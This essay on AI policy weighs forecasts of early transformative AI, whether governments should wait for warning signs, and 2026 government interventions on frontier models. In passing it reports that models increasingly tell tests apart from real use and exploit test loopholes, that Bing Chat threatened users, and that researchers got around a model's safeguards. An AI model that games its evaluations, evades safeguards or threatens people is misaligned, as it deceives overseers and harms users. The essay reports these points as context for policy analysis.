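The faster fall in loss could also have come from delayed progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so a model trained around March 2026 combined two years of research at once. gw estimated that the next big model followed five or six months later. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.08 in six months. Two years of missed progress at the old average rate would account for 0.044 of that, or more if the stalled years had pulled the average down. A one-off catch-up could therefore explain over half of the fall, and possibly nearly all of it. If so, progress should slow once the backlog of research is used up, so the next few models should help to show which explanation is right.

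Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and stressed that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

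The discrepancy has now reversed, since loss has broken sharply from its trend while broad indices of capability have not. On 5 December METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use a long answer, and so in how much they gain from reasoning at length (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). If so, a large improvement in loss can produce a smaller improvement in capability.

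The measurements are also becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities AI needs for research are improving quickly and becoming harder to test. Faster progress makes early arrival more likely, but worse measurements make it harder to tell how close it is, so another year of data may not settle the date.

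### Moving the forecast and narrowing it

The evidence since July is a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner than Ord did, but a much weaker reason to be sure of the date. It is still unclear whether AI can found new fields, whether research labour can replace computing power, and whether governments will intervene.

A forecast can move earlier while staying just as wide in proportion. If you halve every waiting time in Ord's forecast, the 10th percentile moves from 3 years away to 1.5, the median from 12 to 6, and the 90th percentile from 100 to 50. The chance of arrival within five years doubles to about 40%, which was the chance of arrival within ten years in Ord's original forecast.

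The table compares this with narrower forecasts. The last column applies the test from Ord's book example. It shows how much better a project must be if its benefits come only after five years rather than immediately. The two invented narrow forecasts and the five-year figure for Kokotajlo assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival | Chance within five years | How many times better a five-year project must be |
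|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 3, 12, 100 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Ord's, with every wait halved | 1.5, 6, 50 | about 40% | about 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo, as reported in July 2026 | 0.75, 4, 14 | nearly 60% | about 2.4 |
| Same median as Ord's, but narrow | 8, 12, 18 | under 1% | 1.0 |
| Early and narrow | 1.5, 3, 6 | about 83% | about 6 |

Narrowing the range of likely arrival dates would by itself weaken the case for preparing for early transformative AI. If planners became confident that it was 8 to 18 years away, they could drop most emergency measures and start the slow projects immediately. A government would need that forecast before it could safely relax, and nothing that happened in 2026 supports it.

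An earlier forecast calls for a bigger hedge against early arrival. If returns are logarithmic, society should divide its preparation in proportion to the probabilities, so with a 40% chance of arrival in the next five years, two-fifths of the effort should go to that period and the rest to later dates. An individual planner may have to put an even larger share into early arrival. In the earlier worked example, where other people had neglected early arrival, she would spend her whole budget on it once its probability passed about 29%. That still wouldn't be a bet in Ord's sense, because she would be relying on other people's work to cover the later dates.

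Only a forecast that is both early and narrow comes close to justifying a bet on early arrival by society as a whole. If there is an 83% chance that transformative AI arrives before a five-year project pays off, the project has to be about six times as good as a quick one, and most are not. Some of the tenfold opportunities that Ord describes would still meet that threshold.

New evidence could push forecasts in that direction. The AI Futures Project told its reader that a year of data should reduce uncertainty on average. It said forecasters would probably become slightly more confident if AI seemed closer, and possibly less confident if it seemed further away. Kokotajlo's change by July fits that pattern, but he still gave a roughly 40% chance that AI matching the top human experts was more than five years away. A funder who used his forecast instead of Ord's would reject more long projects,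 but would still have reason to fund any that were at least two and a half times as good as the quick alternative.

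## Whether preparation can wait for clearer signs

Ord thinks that waiting for clearer signs before preparing for transformative AI has little option value, the economists' term for the benefit of postponing a decision that is hard to reverse. A planner who accepts that transformative AI might come soon could still keep her money until next year, when she will know more, and may then avoid paying for emergency plans that nobody needs or that deal with the wrong emergency. But Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have only blunt responses left.

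Many people in AI policy presume instead that governments should have good evidence of a danger before they do anything drastic about it. Part of the disagreement is factual and depends on how likely governments are to get a warning early enough to use.

### How reliable a warning has to be

Take an invented example. Early arrival has a 20% chance, being unprepared for it costs 100, and preparing costs 5 and prevents all of that harm. A government that waits will get a usable warning with probability *q*, and can then prepare at the same cost. Acting now costs 5 whatever happens. The average cost of waiting is

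0.2 × (5*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 20 − 19*q*

Acting costs 5. Waiting costs less than that on average only if *q*, the chance of a usable warning, is above about 0.79, so the government should wait only if it thinks a warning is that likely. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs 10.5 on average, more than twice as much as acting.

Expensive preparations are easier to postpone:

| Cost of preparing | Waiting is better if the chance of a usable warning is above |
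|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 15 | 29% |
| 20 | 0% |

A government could, without inconsistency, write an evacuation plan today and delay a measure that costs fifteen times as much. The threshold also depends on the chance of early arrival. If that chance rises to 40%, as it does when every waiting time in Ord's forecast is halved, preparation that costs 5 can wait only if the chance of a warning is above 92%.

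The example favors waiting because it assumes that late preparation works as well as early preparation. Suppose a government that starts after the warning can prevent only half the harm. Waiting then costs 11 even if the warning is certain. With a guaranteed warning, waiting is better only if late preparation would prevent more than 80% of the harm. Ord can therefore accept that a warning will come and still recommend starting now, at least for work that takes more than a few weeks, such as training inspectors.

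But the example also favors acting now, because it assumes that the government already knows what to prepare. If it guesses badly and its early work prevents only half the harm, acting now costs 15 on average (5 for the work, plus a 20% chance of losing 50). If waiting would let it choose correctly, it should wait whenever the chance of a warning is above 26%. So the choice depends heavily on whether a measure is more likely to fail because the government introduced it too late or because it designed it too soon.

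### Option value on both sides

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental policy. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, pointed out that acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects. A government that acts can't get its money back, which favours waiting, but some pollution damage is permanent, which favours acting.

In his worked example, a policy that ends a source of pollution costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But if the government waits ten years, it will learn whether the pollution is more or less harmful than expected, and it can drop the policy if the news is good. Waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollution clears from the environment half as fast, the damage is harder to reverse, and acting immediately is better by $162 million.

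Pindyck also found that more uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When he widened the range of possible harm without changing the average, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. Ord, by contrast, treats wide uncertainty as a reason to begin. But Pindyck assumes that the government will learn how harmful the pollution is after ten years, and that waiting means ten more years of pollution. A government waiting for clearer signs about AI might not get them until it is too late to respond.

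Option value can also be a reason to slow the technology down. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled an economy that can switch to a more productive technology, which may turn out to be disastrous. Some industries can't switch back if disaster strikes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least damage.

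In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear. Half the industries using the technology by then cannot stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower for the more productive technology because the model assumes that its misuse does more damage. The exact durations deserve little weight, since Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the right values for the inputs.

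They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed how much this assumption matters. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.4 on average. But if people can discover the damage only by using the technology, and can stop afterwards, trying it is worthwhile. The 65% chance that it proves harmless adds an expected benefit of 0.65 in the second period, for a total expected gain of 0.25.

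Gans's argument works well for chatbots in schools or software that screens job applicants, provided people can withdraw them, but not for a system that could take over, because nobody could stop using it after discovering the harm. A government could apply both models by letting people use weaker systems and learn from the accidents, while demanding much more evidence about systems whose failure might be permanent. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose something similar in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which a regulator decides whether a new system can be released immediately or must go through a restricted trial first.

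### The case for evidence first

The case for demanding evidence is strongest for policies that commit a government heavily. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that such policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. Without this research, a government may restrict a model for giving out information that anyone could find with a search engine, and the danger will remain. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future harms from advanced AI.

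The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't recommend specific policies.

Critics of the evidence-first view think it assumes that evidence will appear if governments wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and his co-authors also warn that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before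 the launch that destroyed it. In the debates over tobacco and climate change, industries called for more research to delay regulation long after the danger was reasonably clear.

People can make that accusation against almost anyone who asks for evidence, so it doesn't settle whether a particular request is reasonable. The paper's distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, is more useful. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing information.

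They list 15 measures of the second sort, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and a register of the most advanced models. By their count, the European Union had fully enacted nine of them by February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully enacted one, a government institute that studies AI risks. Companies may object to the paperwork, but the largest developers had already promised to carry out some of the most burdensome measures. These rules probably belong near the top of the table above, where a government can justify waiting only if it is very sure it will get a warning. They would also make a warning more likely, provided the government employs people who can understand the reports.

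*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Anyone who accepts this definition can demand evidence without waiting for a disaster. If only past harm counted, a government that required evidence before preparing could not prepare for the first AI takeover.

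### Commitments that depend on a test

Governments and companies can also decide now what they will do if a model shows a particular ability. This lets people who disagree about timelines agree on a plan, because someone who thinks AI won't be able to run its own research before 2045 gives up little by promising to restrict any model that can.

Such commitments are most useful for expensive measures. Suppose a measure costs 15 in the earlier example, and the chance of a usable warning is only 20%. Acting now costs 15, and waiting costs 16.6. If the government spends 1 on monitoring that raises the chance of a warning to 80%, the total cost of waiting falls to 7.4. If the monitoring also wrongly triggered the measure in a quarter of the cases where AI came late, the total would be 10.4, still less than the cost of acting now.

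Companies already make commitments like this. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They acted without proof that the models were dangerous, which would have taken much longer to get.

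A commitment of this kind still needs a lot of work in advance. Somebody has to design a test that detects the ability, which is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Someone also needs the authority to enforce the commitment. Most company frameworks are voluntary, and a company that reaches its own limit while a rival is catching up will be tempted to raise the limit.

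A trigger for action is useful only if the response is ready or the trigger is set low enough to leave time to organise it. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the response takes a year to organise. The ability will double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be at an eighth of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the trigger has to be at a sixty-fourth. A model at that level may look harmless, and officials would find it hard to defend an expensive response. If governments prepared the response beforehand and could carry it out in a month, they could set the trigger much closer to the dangerous level and would have fewer false alarms. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" is an attempt to prepare a response in this way.

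### Who would see the warning

In the example, *q* is a single number, but a warning is usable only if a sign appears early enough, people outside the company see it, they agree on what it means, and a government acts in time. If each step has a 90% chance of success given the ones before it, the chance that all four succeed is 66%, which is below the 79% threshold. Each step would need about a 94% chance to reach that threshold.

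Seeing the sign may be the hardest step, because AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. A company that automated its own research might not release a resulting product until the process was well advanced. Ord said in July that he couldn't rule out that transformative AI already existed out of public view, though he thought it unlikely. Tests before release would come too late in such a case. This is why it matters that Casper and colleagues want companies to register their most advanced models whether or not they plan to release them.

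METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can sometimes look inside a company, but METR needed Anthropic's cooperation and couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Experts still disagree about what the study means, so it probably wouldn't have given a minister the clear sign they were waiting for.

Ord's hopes for a treaty between the United States and China depend on visible warnings, because he expects that if progress is gradual, leaders will eventually see the danger in existing systems. This seems to conflict with his claim that the timing will remain uncertain almost until transformative AI arrives. The two views are compatible if leaders can become convinced of the danger without knowing how long they have. But they might then have only a year or two to negotiate, so diplomats would need to have worked out verification methods beforehand.

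### How governments have responded so far

A recent reversal in the United States gives some idea of how quickly governments can act. President Biden had ordered the leading AI laboratories to share the results of their safety tests with the federal government, which would have helped it see warnings. President Trump revoked that order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

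Trump signed a partial replacement over 16 months later, on 2 June 2026. By then AI models could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, which Mondaq describes as the reason for the change of policy. He had been due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30 (BGR Group, 2026).

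The order gave officials 60 days to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for early access, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. They seem to have finished roughly on time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that they completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Two months is fast for a government, but the danger the order addressed had already appeared. The order is aimed at cyberattacks, so a model that was very good at AI research but unremarkable at hacking might not qualify for the early-access system.

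Ten days after Trump signed the order, and long before the framework was ready, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Anthropic withdrew both models. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but at first only American organisations could use Mythos 5.

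This shows that the American government can take a leading model out of use very quickly, which is a point in favour of waiting. But the measure was badly aimed. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a chaotic ban on foreign users, and a way around the safeguards would work just as well for an American. The government used export controls, a power it already had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and noted that Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of Claude, so people could reasonably wonder whether safety was the only motive.

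A ban on using a released model is close to what Ord means by a knee-jerk response, and it wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using that model to build the next one. Ord associates the danger of companies using their models this way with very early arrival.

The government later intervened in other releases. By late June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Yet the June order includes a clause, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, stating that it creates no compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, and a government that decides each case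 from scratch will probably decide some of them badly.

Legislation and diplomacy take much longer. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but an amendment this July postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the first of those duties will apply about four years after the vote. Some supporters of evidence-first policy may welcome the delay. The duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so they would have done little to prepare Europe for an AI takeover even if they had come sooner.

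Governments at the United Nations talked about autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed, this November, to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. Thirteen years is longer than Ord's median estimate of the time until transformative AI. If an agreement on superintelligence took as long, governments would have to start well before they had clear evidence that they needed one.

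The United States and China have moved faster. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to use during AI incidents. The channel is a sensible step because an accident in one country could look like an attack from the other. A channel is also much easier to set up than a treaty, but its value will depend on whether officials use it in a crisis.

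### What a plan for early arrival would need

Most of these measures help governments find out what AI can do. The United Kingdom has had an institute for testing advanced models since 2023, and Germany is planning one. According to LawAI, the German institute's remit is unsettled. The National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but a senior official has since suggested a broader one. Such institutes make a usable warning more likely, which helps a government whether or not it intends to wait.

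Officials would still need to know what to do after a warning. An emergency plan for early arrival would specify who can order a company to stop training a model or using it, even internally, and what evidence they need. It would also specify who can check that the company has complied, and how to contact other governments before they misread the order. Officials would have to rehearse the plan, since the events of June suggest that they will otherwise use whatever power is most readily available.

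Writing and rehearsing a plan would cost very little compared with a moratorium or a treaty. If it cost 1 in the earlier example, a government would need to be at least 96% sure of a usable warning to justify putting the work off. The record so far doesn't support nearly that much confidence.
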